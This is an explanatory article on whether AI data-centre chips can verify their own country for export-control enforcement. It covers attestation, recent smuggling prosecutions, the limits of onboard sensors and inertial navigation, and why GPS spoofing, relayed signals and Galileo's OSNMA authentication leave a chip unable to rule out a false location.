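# Why an AI chip cannot establish its own geographic location

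## What must a country rule know, and what does a chip know?

An AI chip is a processor made for data centres, where it trains or runs artificial-intelligence models. Many of the best known come from the Californian company Nvidia and are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because the design was originally for video games. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful of these chips to China and certain other destinations. One proposal is for the chip to help enforce such rules by not running in a country that its export permission does not cover. Whether that can work depends on whether a chip can establish its location when the person holding it does not want it to.

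### Chips, keys and signatures

An AI chip sits in a server next to an ordinary computer, called the host, which starts the chip, sends it data and collects the results. The host runs the operating system and has the network connection, and nearly every message that reaches the chip passes through it. The chip also runs a small amount of its own software, called firmware, which starts the hardware and manages things like speed and power draw. A rule that the chip applies by itself would be in the firmware or in the circuits beneath it.

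Manufacturers protect firmware with digital signatures. The signer holds a secret key, a very long number that nobody else has, and publishes a second number paired with it, the public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and in practice nobody can forge a signature without the secret key.

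A chip can also hold a secret key, different for every chip, and use it to sign statements about itself, called attestations. In a typical exchange, a distant computer called the verifier sends the chip a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The chip signs the nonce together with its serial number and firmware version and sends the result back. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Without the nonce, the chip's holder could record one good answer, change the firmware and replay that answer for years. Nvidia already offers attestation for its recent data-centre chips. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a chip with a built-in 5G radio, notes that Nvidia's attestation covers the state of the firmware and whether a protected mode is switched on, but not physical location.

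### Where chips go after the sale

Export controls rely largely on paperwork. The seller declares a customer and a destination, and nothing in the hardware reveals whether the declaration is false.

On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes an indictment over servers that allegedly went to China under false papers and through third countries. The reason for the detour was that this hardware needed a licence for China but not for Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Earthmade's owner ordered 27 servers in January 2024 for $7.614 million, or about $282,000 each, according to the Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*.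 A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of his partners in the scheme wrote to an official in Malaysia that all 27 had gone on to China. Prosecutors also cite more than $176 million that Earthmade received that year from two shipment companies based in Malaysia. These are all still allegations.

In a similar, earlier case in California, prosecutors charged two people behind ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, in August 2025 with exporting AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars without a licence. The evidence in the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* again comes mostly from records: at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, no payment from the firms named as recipients, and numerous payments from companies in Hong Kong and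 China. That announcement, too, reported accusations rather than findings. In another case, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to court documents cited by the Justice Department, they exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million.

Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the two Californian cases, investigators pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, without any information from the chips. (Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export permission does not cover.) The arrest came more than two and a half years after Earthmade ordered the 27 servers, a long time in the working life of a chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that export officials have no accurate and reliable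 way to learn where the chips are in use. In-person inspections can also fail. The indictment in the Super Micro case describes "dummy" servers staged for a Commerce Department inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification.

This matters to honest buyers too. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the US government may extend the controls to third countries if it fears smuggling through them. Reliable evidence of where chips end up, and a way to deactivate them in forbidden countries, could let sales to third countries continue.

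### Facts inside the chip and facts outside it

Some rules about chips, such as "run only signed firmware", concern only the chip. At start-up, a fixed circuit reads the firmware, checks its signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and then starts the firmware or halts. The person holding the chip can supply any file, but the check fails unless the manufacturer's secret key produced the signature, whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. A cap on the number of operations is similar, because a chip can count its own operations.

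To obey the rule "Do not run in country X," a chip must distinguish one country from another. If two chips of the same model have the same firmware, placing one in Kuala Lumpur and the other in Shenzhen creates no difference in their circuits. Whether a chip runs is a function *f*(*s*, *x*) of what it has stored, *s*, and the signals that reach it from outside, *x*, such as messages, radio waves, voltages and temperature. If somebody in Shenzhen can reproduce the signals that the chip would have received in Kuala Lumpur, then *x* and *f*(*s*, *x*) are the same in both places. Better firmware changes *f* but does not solve this problem. A country rule therefore needs at least one signal that a cheat cannot reproduce in the wrong country.

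The rule requires knowing only which country the chip is in while it is running, not its street address. How hard that is depends on the border. IAPS gives rough distances of 600 km from Qingdao in China to Seoul, 300 km from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur, and 100 km from Gdansk in Poland to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A method that errs by up to 200 km can tell Seoul from Qingdao but not Gdansk from Kaliningrad. The rule's negative wording also helps someone hiding a chip in China, who, IAPS notes, may not care where it appears to be as long as the location is plausibly outside China.

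How much of *x* a cheat can reproduce depends on the threat model, the list of things an opponent can do. The opponent here is the chip's owner, meaning whoever physically holds it. In a smuggling case, that is the final buyer, not the party named on the export form. The owner picks the building, supplies the electricity, administers the host and runs the network. Rajaraman and colleagues assume such an opponent, who can delay, drop, record, replay or forward any transmission and can operate a mobile base station. They also assume that the chip's package resists tampering.

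This picture of the owner is too harsh in many cases. IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. A large American technology company would spend little on cheating and has a reputation to lose, so a weak check backed by the threat of punishment may be enough. A shell company will spend more but still wants to stay hidden. A hostile state will spend heavily and does not mind being discovered. But the check is meant to catch buyers of diverted chips, who have already shown that they will break the rule, and a check that works only on law-abiding owners would miss them.

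It is generous to assume that the chip's interior is sealed. O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against physical attack by well-funded opponents, possibly including states, as a matter for further research. An owner who extracted the secret key could have any laptop, anywhere, sign in the chip's name, which would defeat any location scheme that relies on that key. Assuming a sealed interior sets this danger aside and simplifies the problem, but the owner can still deceive the chip from outside without tampering with it.

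### Sensing, being sure and proving

The phrase "a chip that knows its location" conflates three tasks. Sensing a location means getting a reading, such as the coordinates from a satellite receiver. Being sure of a location means having grounds to rule out that someone faked the reading, since a transmitter in the same room can make the receiver output false coordinates that look just as exact. Proving a location means giving those grounds to someone far away over a network that the chip's owner controls.

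A signature establishes which chip produced a message and that nobody altered the message on the way, but not that the location in it is correct. Suppose that an owner in Shenzhen feeds a chip false satellite signals for Kuala Lumpur, which engineers call spoofing. The chip computes coordinates in Kuala Lumpur, adds the verifier's nonce, signs the message and sends it. The chip is genuine, its firmware is intact, the nonce is fresh and the signature is valid, but the reported location is false. For this reason, IAPS asks that a location verification method be secure against people with a strong motive to falsify its results, as well as accurate.

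A verifier with some way to measure the chip's distance from outside could also be confident of the chip's location, even if the chip had sensed nothing. A chip that applies the rule by itself, without reporting to anyone, does not have to prove its location. In this arrangement, called local enforcement, the only difficulty is for the chip to determine its location reliably.

### When the evidence is missing

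Any location check will sometimes return no answer because a line is down or a server is busy. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the chip will then keep running (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

A country rule is defeated if the chip fails open, meaning that it keeps running when its location check cannot be completed. IAPS distinguishes between spoofing a location system and blocking it. Spoofing takes some equipment and skill, but blocking can be as easy as unplugging a network cable, and a chip in Shenzhen that fails open will then keep computing as if it had passed. Software that the owner installs voluntarily has the same weakness. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the operator can disable or remove the reporting program in Nvidia's opt-in fleet service. A missing report may still help an investigator, and IAPS lists chips that stop reporting among the suspicious cases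 that regulators could follow up, but it does not show which country the chip is in or stop the chip from running.

Failing closed takes the cable trick away, at some cost to honest owners. IAPS describes "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify. Under such a rule a broken line can halt a data centre that has done nothing wrong. How much harm this does depends on what "halt" means. In the simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, an honest chip fails about one check in a thousand because its reply happens to arrive late. If a single failure locked the chip for good, and failures were independent, the chance of losing an honest chip within 1,000 checks would be

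1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

The simulated result was close to that. When the researchers applied a permanent lock to their recorded checks, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. When a failed check paused the chip only until its next successful check, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. A simulation of 20 chips cannot establish the error rate of a real system, but it shows that shutting down a chip after a failed check is tolerable only if the chip can recover. IAPS also mentions a softer penalty, in which the chip keeps running but has slower connections to neighbouring chips until the owner resolves the problem.

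Even a well-designed fail-closed rule forces the owner to produce evidence but does not make that evidence true. A dishonest owner can still try spoofing, or try a relay, which forwards genuine messages between two places to make a device seem to be somewhere it is not.

A chip that stops when evidence runs out also seems to need a permanent connection to some authority. Owners may object because they do not want an outsider to learn where their chips are. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could give governments a surveillance tool. Owners may also object to the connection itself, because some keep their machines off the internet and others do not want their business to depend on a distant server.

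"No contact" is a much stricter requirement than "no reporting". Someone who calls the speaking clock makes contact without deliberately reporting where he is. Similarly, a chip could exchange messages with a server, use them to work out whether it may run, and keep the result to itself. The server might still learn something about the chip's location, so this design may not fully achieve "no reporting". "No contact" rules out every exchange of messages, leaving the chip with only what its own sensors pick up in a building that the owner chose.

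## Can a chip work out where it is from its own sensors?

A chip that exchanges no messages with outside servers still receives signals. Its host gives it a network address and the time, its temperature depends on the building's cooling, and a manufacturer could add sensors for air pressure, magnetism or motion. But if the owner controls the chip's surroundings, no program can reliably infer the country from these signals, and the argument for this is short.

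### The argument from reproducible inputs

The function *f*(*s*, *x*) described a single decision, but a chip can also remember earlier signals and compare them with later ones. To allow for this, let *s*ₜ be what the chip has stored at step *t*, and *x*ₜ what reaches it from outside during that step. Then

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ),

where *F* stands for the circuits and the firmware. Whether the chip runs or refuses to run depends only on its state. The argument then goes as follows:

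1. Take one chip as it leaves the factory, in state *s*₀, and consider two possible futures. In one, the owner installs it in country A, where it may run. In the other, the owner installs it in country B, where it should refuse.
2. Suppose that the owner in B can feed the chip, step by step, the same inputs that it would have received in A.
3. After one step the chip is in state *F*(*s*₀, *x*₀) in both futures. The next input is also the same in both, so the states still match after two steps, after three, and so on.
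4. At every step, therefore, the chip either runs in both futures or refuses in both. No program can make it run in A and refuse in B.

Random numbers do not help, because a chip's random-number circuit gives the same odds in both countries, so the chance of a refusal is also the same. The imitation does not have to be perfect either. Suppose no test flags the imitated inputs more than one percentage point more often than the real ones. Firmware that refuses 99% of the time in B must then refuse at least 98% of the time in A. In practice the imitation can be even less accurate, because the firmware has to accept every condition that honest owners in A might produce, including heatwaves and broken fans.

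The argument has two premises. The first, *control*, is that the owner in B decides what reaches the chip. The second, *copying*, is that the owner can produce in B the inputs the chip would have received in A.

An obvious way to address the problem of control is to seal the sensor in with the chip and sign its readings. Researchers have tried this for phones. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* notes that users can easily fabricate sensor readings, and proposes signing them with the help of a security chip. In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors*, Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built a working version around a satellite receiver. Their demonstration program, TrustedDrive, opens part of a disk only if the receiver's reading is inside a chosen perimeter, such as a company's premises. If the perimeter were a national border, the program would apply a country rule to that part of the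 disk.

A signed sensor reading can still be false, like any signed statement. Liu and colleagues treat manipulation of the sensor's surroundings, such as holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor, as out of scope. Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, in *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*, built a similar signing device for temperature and location, and concede that someone could fake the events it records. The owner can therefore still control the signed reading of any quantity they can set inside the building.

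Copying would fail if some signals were impossible to duplicate. Cryptographers have studied this question in position-based cryptography, where a device has no secret key and its position is its only credential. Trusted stations send messages to the claimed position and check that the answers come back on time. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) reports a 2009 result by Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky that no such protocol is secure against several cheats working together, even if it uses mathematical problems that no cheat can solve. *The Garden-Hose Game* (2011) explains that the attack works because each cheat can store everything it receives and also send it to accomplices elsewhere. A cheat close to each station can then answer on time with nobody at the claimed position. Chandran and colleagues did find a protocol that is secure against cheats who can intercept only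 a limited amount of information, but *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* considers that limit hard to justify in practice.

No quantum scheme is unconditionally secure against the attack, according to *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012), because cheats can prepare by sharing pairs of entangled particles. The paper also recounts that researchers had hoped quantum schemes would defeat the attack, since quantum information cannot be copied. Some schemes may still require more entangled pairs than any real cheat could manage. All these results assume that the device holds no secret, which is not true of an AI chip with a key inside it.

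### Network addresses, Wi-Fi names and clocks

An IP address is the number that routers use to deliver internet traffic to a machine. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019), websites find the location for an address in look-up tables, which specialist companies compile from public registries and routing information. These tables can take a long time to be updated when an address changes hands. A visitor can also appear to be in Malaysia by sending traffic through a machine there, because the website then receives that machine's address.

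Deceiving an AI chip is even easier. The chip normally learns the network address from its host, and the owner can make the host report any address. Even a correct address may not help, because machines in data centres often have private addresses that thousands of other networks also use. To look up the location of a public address, the chip would need either a stored table, which goes out of date, or a new one delivered over the owner's network.

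Phones also estimate their position from the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks and from mobile masts. IAPS puts the accuracy at about 50 to 500 metres in good conditions. An AI chip would typically need an added antenna to use these methods, and anyone can give a Wi-Fi network any name. IAPS cites one demonstration of such deception that cost less than $120. The maps behind the method also need upkeep. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys calls Google's old survey of Wi-Fi hotspots "quite obsolete". IAPS judges that simple address tracking is still likely to catch especially careless cheats.

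Websites sometimes infer a visitor's location from the browser's language and time zone, but on a server the owner chooses both settings. Even a correct time zone setting would not reveal that a chip had been diverted from Malaysia to China, because Malaysia, Singapore and China all set their clocks eight hours ahead of universal time. Universal time is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about location. The chip's oscillator, the component that paces its circuits, measures only elapsed time.

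### Air, magnetism and mains power

The thermometers inside an AI chip mostly reflect how hard the chip is working and how strongly its owner cools it. A barometer is slightly more informative. Air pressure is normally about 101,000 pascals at sea level, falls by about 12 pascals for each metre of height near there, and changes with the weather. Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are both close to sea level, so a single reading cannot distinguish them. Several weeks of readings might, because the two cities have different weather, but the chip would need trustworthy Malaysian weather records for comparison. The owner could also put the server in an airtight cabinet and use a pump to reproduce the pressure changes recorded in Kuala Lumpur.

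A chip cannot reliably work out its location from a magnetic sensor, even though the Earth's magnetic field differs in strength and angle from place to place. Steel racks and heavy electric currents in a data centre distort the field, and the owner can replace it with another by running current through coils around the server. This would take far less precision than physicists already achieve, because the firmware must tolerate the magnetic disturbances of an ordinary server room. For comparison, Nagamori, Hatano and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fine-structure Raman interferometry with metastable barium for magnetically resilient inertial sensing* that an extremely accurate motion sensor using rubidium atoms would need a field that varies by less than about 12 microtesla per metre. They note that this often takes optimised shielding and custom-made coils.

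Mains electricity alternates 50 times a second in some countries and 60 times in others. China, Malaysia and Singapore all use 50 hertz, so the difference would not expose this route. Power supplies also convert the alternating current to direct current at about one volt before it reaches the chip, leaving at most a faint ripple. A grid's exact frequency varies slightly over time, in a pattern common to the whole grid, and forensic examiners use such patterns to date sound recordings. To use this pattern, a chip would have to detect the ripple and compare it with a trusted record of the Malaysian grid. The owner can defeat this check by running the server from batteries through an inverter, which generates alternating current at whatever frequency the owner selects.

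### Gravity and the Earth's rotation

The control premise is weaker for gravity, because no cabinet can block it. By the standard formula, gravity at sea level is about 9.780 m/s² at the latitude of Kuala Lumpur and 9.788 m/s² at that of Shenzhen. A good accelerometer could detect the difference of roughly 0.0074 m/s². But gravity also weakens with height, so a reading of 9.780 m/s² could come from sea level in Kuala Lumpur or from about 2,400 metres up at Shenzhen's latitude. Many places at sea level also share the same value.

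The gravity gradient, the rate at which gravity changes over short distances, depends more on the local terrain. *Position fixing with cold atom gravity gradiometers* (2022) studies how a vehicle's navigation system could use it to find a position. Inside a data centre, an owner can easily disturb the signal by rearranging server racks. A full rack can weigh one tonne, and that much material a metre away changes the gradient by about 4% of the Earth's normal vertical gradient.

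The Earth's rotation is harder to fake. A stationary gyroscope, which measures rotation, can detect the planet's turn of 15 degrees an hour. The angle between the Earth's axis and the direction of gravity gives the latitude. A navigation-grade gyroscope drifts by less than 0.01 degrees an hour, according to *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022). An error of that size would shift the calculated latitude by only about 4 km. The owner could mount the server on a slowly turning platform to distort the gyroscope's reading, but turning it about any axis other than the vertical would also tilt it, and accelerometers would register the tilt.

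A gyroscope at rest could therefore reveal that a chip is not in Kuala Lumpur. It could not show that the chip is in China, because parts of Taiwan, Vietnam and India have the same latitude as Shenzhen. The larger practical obstacle is that navigation-grade gyroscopes are not built into processor packages. *Development of compact cold-atom sensors for inertial navigation* (Battelier, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) reports that ring-laser and fibre-optic designs dominate the market for these gyroscopes. Both are separate instruments, so the owner can leave one in Kuala Lumpur and forward its signed readings to Shenzhen. A gyroscope of this quality small enough to seal inside the chip would be an exception to the argument, at least for latitude.

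### Motion sensors and drift

A chip could track how far it had moved instead of recognising a place. Submarines and aircraft do this with inertial navigation. Gyroscopes track which way the device is facing, and accelerometers measure its acceleration. A computer subtracts gravity, adds up the accelerations to get the velocity, and adds up the velocities to get the distance from the starting point. *Inertial Navigation*, a chapter in a navigation manual, compares this to dead reckoning, the old method of estimating a ship's position from its speed and heading.

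Small errors grow quickly because the computer adds them up twice. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, simple double integration gives a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. With *b* = 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of normal gravity, this is

½ × 0.001 × 3,600² ≈ 6,500 metres after an hour,

½ × 0.001 × 86,400² ≈ 3,700,000 metres after a day.

Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so within a day, a chip that had never moved could no longer distinguish between the two cities.

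Real inertial navigators do better because they take the Earth's curvature into account. Suppose that a navigator's calculated position is too far east by a distance *r*. Its calculated "down" is then tilted by an angle of about *r*/*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. When the computer subtracts gravity in this slightly wrong direction, an apparent acceleration of about *gr*/*R* remains, where *g* is the strength of gravity, and it pushes the calculated position back to the west. The position error therefore swings back and forth instead of growing without limit. For a stationary navigator, Nagamori and colleagues give it as

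*r*(*t*) = (*Rb*/*g*) × (1 − cos *ωt*),

where *ω* = √(*g*/*R*), so that one swing takes about 84 minutes. With *b* = 0.001 m/s², the error never exceeds about 1.3 km.

Gyroscope errors have no such limit, because a constant drift slowly rotates the navigator's model of the Earth and the position error keeps growing. The classification by Battelier and colleagues shows how much the position error depends on sensor quality. Its distances are the amplitude of the 84-minute swing for accelerometers and the error after one hour for gyroscopes.

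| Grade | Accelerometer error (thousandths of *g*) | Position error | Gyroscope drift (degrees per hour) | Position error after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | over 50 | over 320 km | over 100 | over 11,000 km |
| Tactical | 1 | 6.4 km | 1–10 | 110–1,100 km |
| Intermediate | 0.1 | 0.64 km | 0.01–1 | 1.1–110 km |
| Navigation | 0.05 | 0.32 km | under 0.01 | under 1.1 km |
| Strategic | 0.005 | 0.032 km | under 0.001 | under 0.11 km |

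Sensors small and cheap enough to put in every AI chip are in the upper rows of the table. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, found that a system built from miniature sensors was on average more than 150 metres off after 60 seconds. Adding magnetic sensors reduced this to around 5 metres, but the owner of an AI chip controls the magnetic field around it. Miniature sensors have improved since 2007, but even a navigation-grade gyroscope that drifts by 0.01 degrees an hour would be off by about 800 km after a month.

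Drift alone does not rule out inertial navigation, because the best instruments are accurate enough for a rule about which country a chip is in. Nagamori and colleagues report that the most accurate systems are approaching an error of one nautical mile (1.85 km) a month without outside help. If that error grew steadily, it would reach about 110 km in five years, which is small compared with the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. A chip in a rack could also reduce drift by treating long periods without vibration as standing still.

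The need for a trusted starting point is a more fundamental problem. Motion sensors measure changes, so the computer must begin with a known position and orientation, as Battelier and colleagues note. An owner who enters the starting point can enter a false one. The manufacturer could set it at the factory instead, but the sensors would then need power throughout the journey to the customer, and chips normally travel switched off. Timed location checks have the same gap, because chips cannot answer a server's challenges during shipping and storage, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

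Even after a chip is installed with the correct position, its sensors cannot record movement while the power is off. Suppose a trusted technician sets the position in Kuala Lumpur, and the owner later switches the server off, flies it to Shenzhen and switches it on again. The sensors record a motionless rack before and after the flight but nothing in between, so the stored position is still Kuala Lumpur. If the server had stayed on, the owner could not easily have hidden the flight from a sensor sealed inside the chip.

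A battery in the sealed package could keep the sensors running, but the owner can wait until it runs out. The chip must then either accept its last stored position (fail open) or refuse to run until someone trusted sets the position again (fail closed), even if the owner is honest and the battery simply ran out. Motion sensors may still be useful as alarms, since detecting that a chip has moved takes much less accuracy than calculating where it went.

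### A reply that the owner cannot produce in time

A chip could also try to locate itself by timing replies from servers in known places. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering how the owner of a private data centre can defeat this by setting up machines that imitate Google's servers and answer at their addresses. The chip then measures a delay of five milliseconds to what appears to be a Google server. Best's remedy is for the chip to authenticate the servers' replies.

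Suppose the chip generates a nonce and sends it to a server in Singapore, which signs it with a secret key and returns the signature. The owner cannot forge the signature or reuse an old one. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses the same principle in reverse, with the server challenging the chip. The challenge must be unpredictable so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The response time then limits how far the chip can be from the server.

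The owner in Shenzhen can still forward the nonce to the real server and bring back the genuine signature, but this takes time. Singapore is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur and 2,600 km from Shenzhen. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least 2 milliseconds from Kuala Lumpur and 17 from Shenzhen. An accomplice next to the server cannot shorten the trip, because the reply still has to reach the chip. If the chip accepts only a correct signature that arrives within 10 milliseconds, the owner in Shenzhen cannot supply one in time.

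This input cannot be copied, so the argument from reproducible inputs does not apply to it. The chip must measure those 10 milliseconds reliably and exchange messages with a server outside the owner's control. Ordinary satellite signals also come from outside the building, but they are one-way broadcasts and contain no answer to a chip's challenge.

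## Why does a satellite receiver not settle the matter?

Satellite positioning is appealing for a rule that a chip applies by itself, because a receiver works almost anywhere on Earth and can be accurate to a few metres. It also sends no signals, so a chip could use one without revealing its location to anyone else. The best-known global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is the American GPS. Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in the same way.

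### Four satellites and a clock error

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts its orbit and the time of sending. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye et al., 2022) gives the travel time for GPS as 65 to 85 milliseconds.

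The weak point is the receiver's clock. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, and an ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose a microsecond every second. Receivers therefore treat their own clock error as one more unknown. If satellite *i* is at position *s*ᵢ, and the receiver is at position *x* with a clock that runs ahead by *b*, the apparent distance is

*ρ*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *cb*.

Engineers call *ρ*ᵢ a pseudorange, because it is the true distance plus an error. The error is the same for every satellite, since the receiver has only one clock. The three coordinates in *x* and the number *b* make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

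The same method works in one dimension with two transmitters. Suppose two radio stations stand at the ends of a straight road 600 km long, and each sends a pulse at exactly noon. A car 150 km from the western station receives the western pulse after 0.5 milliseconds and the eastern one after 1.5. If the car's clock is 3 milliseconds fast, it shows 3.5 and 4.5. The gap is still 1 millisecond, so the eastern station must be 300 km further away than the western one, which puts the car at the 150 km mark. The western pulse must then have taken 0.5 milliseconds, so the clock is 3 milliseconds fast. The calculated position depends only on the differences between arrival times, so anything that shifts all of them equally changes the calculated clock error and not the position.

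### Getting the signal to the chip

Today's data-centre AI chips have neither a satellite receiver nor an antenna. IAPS expects that manufacturers would rather not add hardware to a package already short of space, but a small receiver is a routine component, and reception is the harder problem. Motallebighomi and colleagues give the typical strength of a GPS signal on the ground as −127.5 dBm, or about 0.0000000000000002 watts. Walls weaken it further. *Guidance on the licensing of GNSS repeaters*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites an average indoor loss of 9 decibels at nearby frequencies, or roughly seven-eighths of the power. Reception is probably worse than average in server halls, given the metal and radio noise that IAPS mentions. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that GPS signals often cannot get through data-centre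 walls.

The usual remedy is an antenna outside the building. According to CEPT's *ECC Report 145* (2010), vehicle garages and test laboratories have this problem too, and some use a repeater, which picks up the satellite signals outdoors, amplifies them and retransmits them indoors. According to a footnote in Ofcom's guidance, a receiver that relies on a repeater reports the position of the outdoor antenna, not its own.

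A satellite receiver calculates the position of its antenna, which may not be where the chip is. The difference doesn't matter when the two are a few metres apart, as in a garage. In a data centre, however, the chip's owner would own both the antenna and the line connecting it to the chip, and the signal does not show how long that line is, so the chip could be much farther away.

### Imitated signals

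The owner may not need a real antenna. The operators of civil satellite systems publish their codes and message formats so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets others imitate the signals convincingly. IAPS cites a demonstration of this that cost about $200. It also describes how researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong.

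Aviation now faces spoofing every day. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* describes position errors of hundreds of kilometres, often unnoticed by the user, and lists the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East as areas where spoofing is common. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* reports a UN Institute for Disarmament Research estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, relaying an article in The Telegraph, counts 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, and 1,394, 806 and 1,444 on the same day in the following three years. One aircraft flying over Poland appeared to be in Lima, Peru. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on Georgia Tech research into spoofing at sea.

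False signals regularly cause professional equipment to calculate a position in the wrong country, although totals for how often signals are disrupted are rough. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. The two groups were clearly counting in different ways.

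Pilots also have advantages that an AI chip lacks. According to OBOZ.UA, most spoofing of airliners is a side effect of military defences against drones, and crews can fall back on inertial navigation and ground stations. They also want to know where they are, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip wants the chip to get its location wrong. The owner does not have to overpower the real satellite signals, because the walls of the server hall already block most of them.

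Some receivers resist spoofing with extra hardware, such as several antennas. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so signals that all arrive from one direction are suspicious. IAPS doubts that this equipment would fit on an advanced AI chip. If the antennas were on the roof instead, the owner would control them.

### What authentication adds

A natural response is for the satellites to sign their broadcasts. Galileo now does something close to this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Public testing began in November 2021, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025.

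OSNMA has to fit into spare space in an old message format, 40 bits every two seconds. An ordinary digital signature is several hundred bits long and would take up too much of that, so Galileo mostly uses short tags and releases the keys late:

1. The satellites broadcast the navigation data, along with a short tag that Galileo computed from the data and a secret key.
2. After a fixed delay, they broadcast the key.
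3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain of keys whose root Galileo has signed in the ordinary way.
4. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tag. If the result matches the tag it received earlier, the data are genuine.

Once a key is public, anyone can compute a valid tag for false data, so the check works only if the data and tag arrived before the key was released. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock to confirm this. The allowed clock error depends on the mode, and Motallebighomi and colleagues give a range from 18 seconds to 5 minutes.

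Galileo's operators acknowledge the limits of its authentication service. A table in the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) shows that OSNMA authenticates data but not ranging, the measurement of distance from the signal's arrival. The document adds that OSNMA alone cannot guarantee a genuine position, since that also depends on the receiver. In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the Service Centre says that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing, though it helps systems identify navigation data that fail authentication.

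Other schemes also protect the ranging code, the rapid pattern whose arrival the receiver times. An American proposal for GPS, called Chimera, would replace small pieces of that code with secret markers and release the key to them about six seconds later over a separate network connection, or about three minutes later through the satellites. Chimera was still in testing when Motallebighomi and colleagues described it in 2022. Europe plans two services that would also authenticate ranging. Governments have their own encrypted signals, such as the American military's M-code, which outsiders cannot generate.

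Markers and encryption make it much harder to imitate a signal. They help less against someone who relays a real one, and IAPS warns that even the encrypted signals might be open to replay. All of these schemes establish who made the signal, but not the path it took from the satellite to the receiver.

### A genuine signal, 20 milliseconds late

Suppose that an antenna in Kuala Lumpur receives real satellite signals and a data line carries them to a chip in Shenzhen. They arrive 20 milliseconds later than they would have reached a receiver beside the antenna. Every pseudorange is then too long by the same amount, about 6,000 km, and the equations become

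*ρ*ᵢ = |*x*ₐ − *s*ᵢ| + *c*(*b* + 0.020),

where *x*ₐ is the position of the antenna and the times are in seconds. The receiver solves them in the ordinary way. It finds the position *x*ₐ, accurate to a few metres and 2,500 km from the chip, and a clock error 20 milliseconds larger than the true one. The car on the road would go wrong in the same way. If both pulses were 20 milliseconds late, its clock would show 23.5 and 24.5, and the sums would still put it at the 150 km mark. Motallebighomi and colleagues state the general rule, which is that an equal delay on all the signals leaves the position unchanged.

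A receiver without another source of time cannot detect the extra 6,000 km, which delays the signal by 20 milliseconds. It has nothing to compare the delay with, and corrects for it as it would for an error in its own clock. OSNMA does not detect the delay either. Even its strictest limit is 18 seconds, about 900 times as long, so the data and tags still arrive well before the key is released. Chimera's markers would also pass, because they are genuine.

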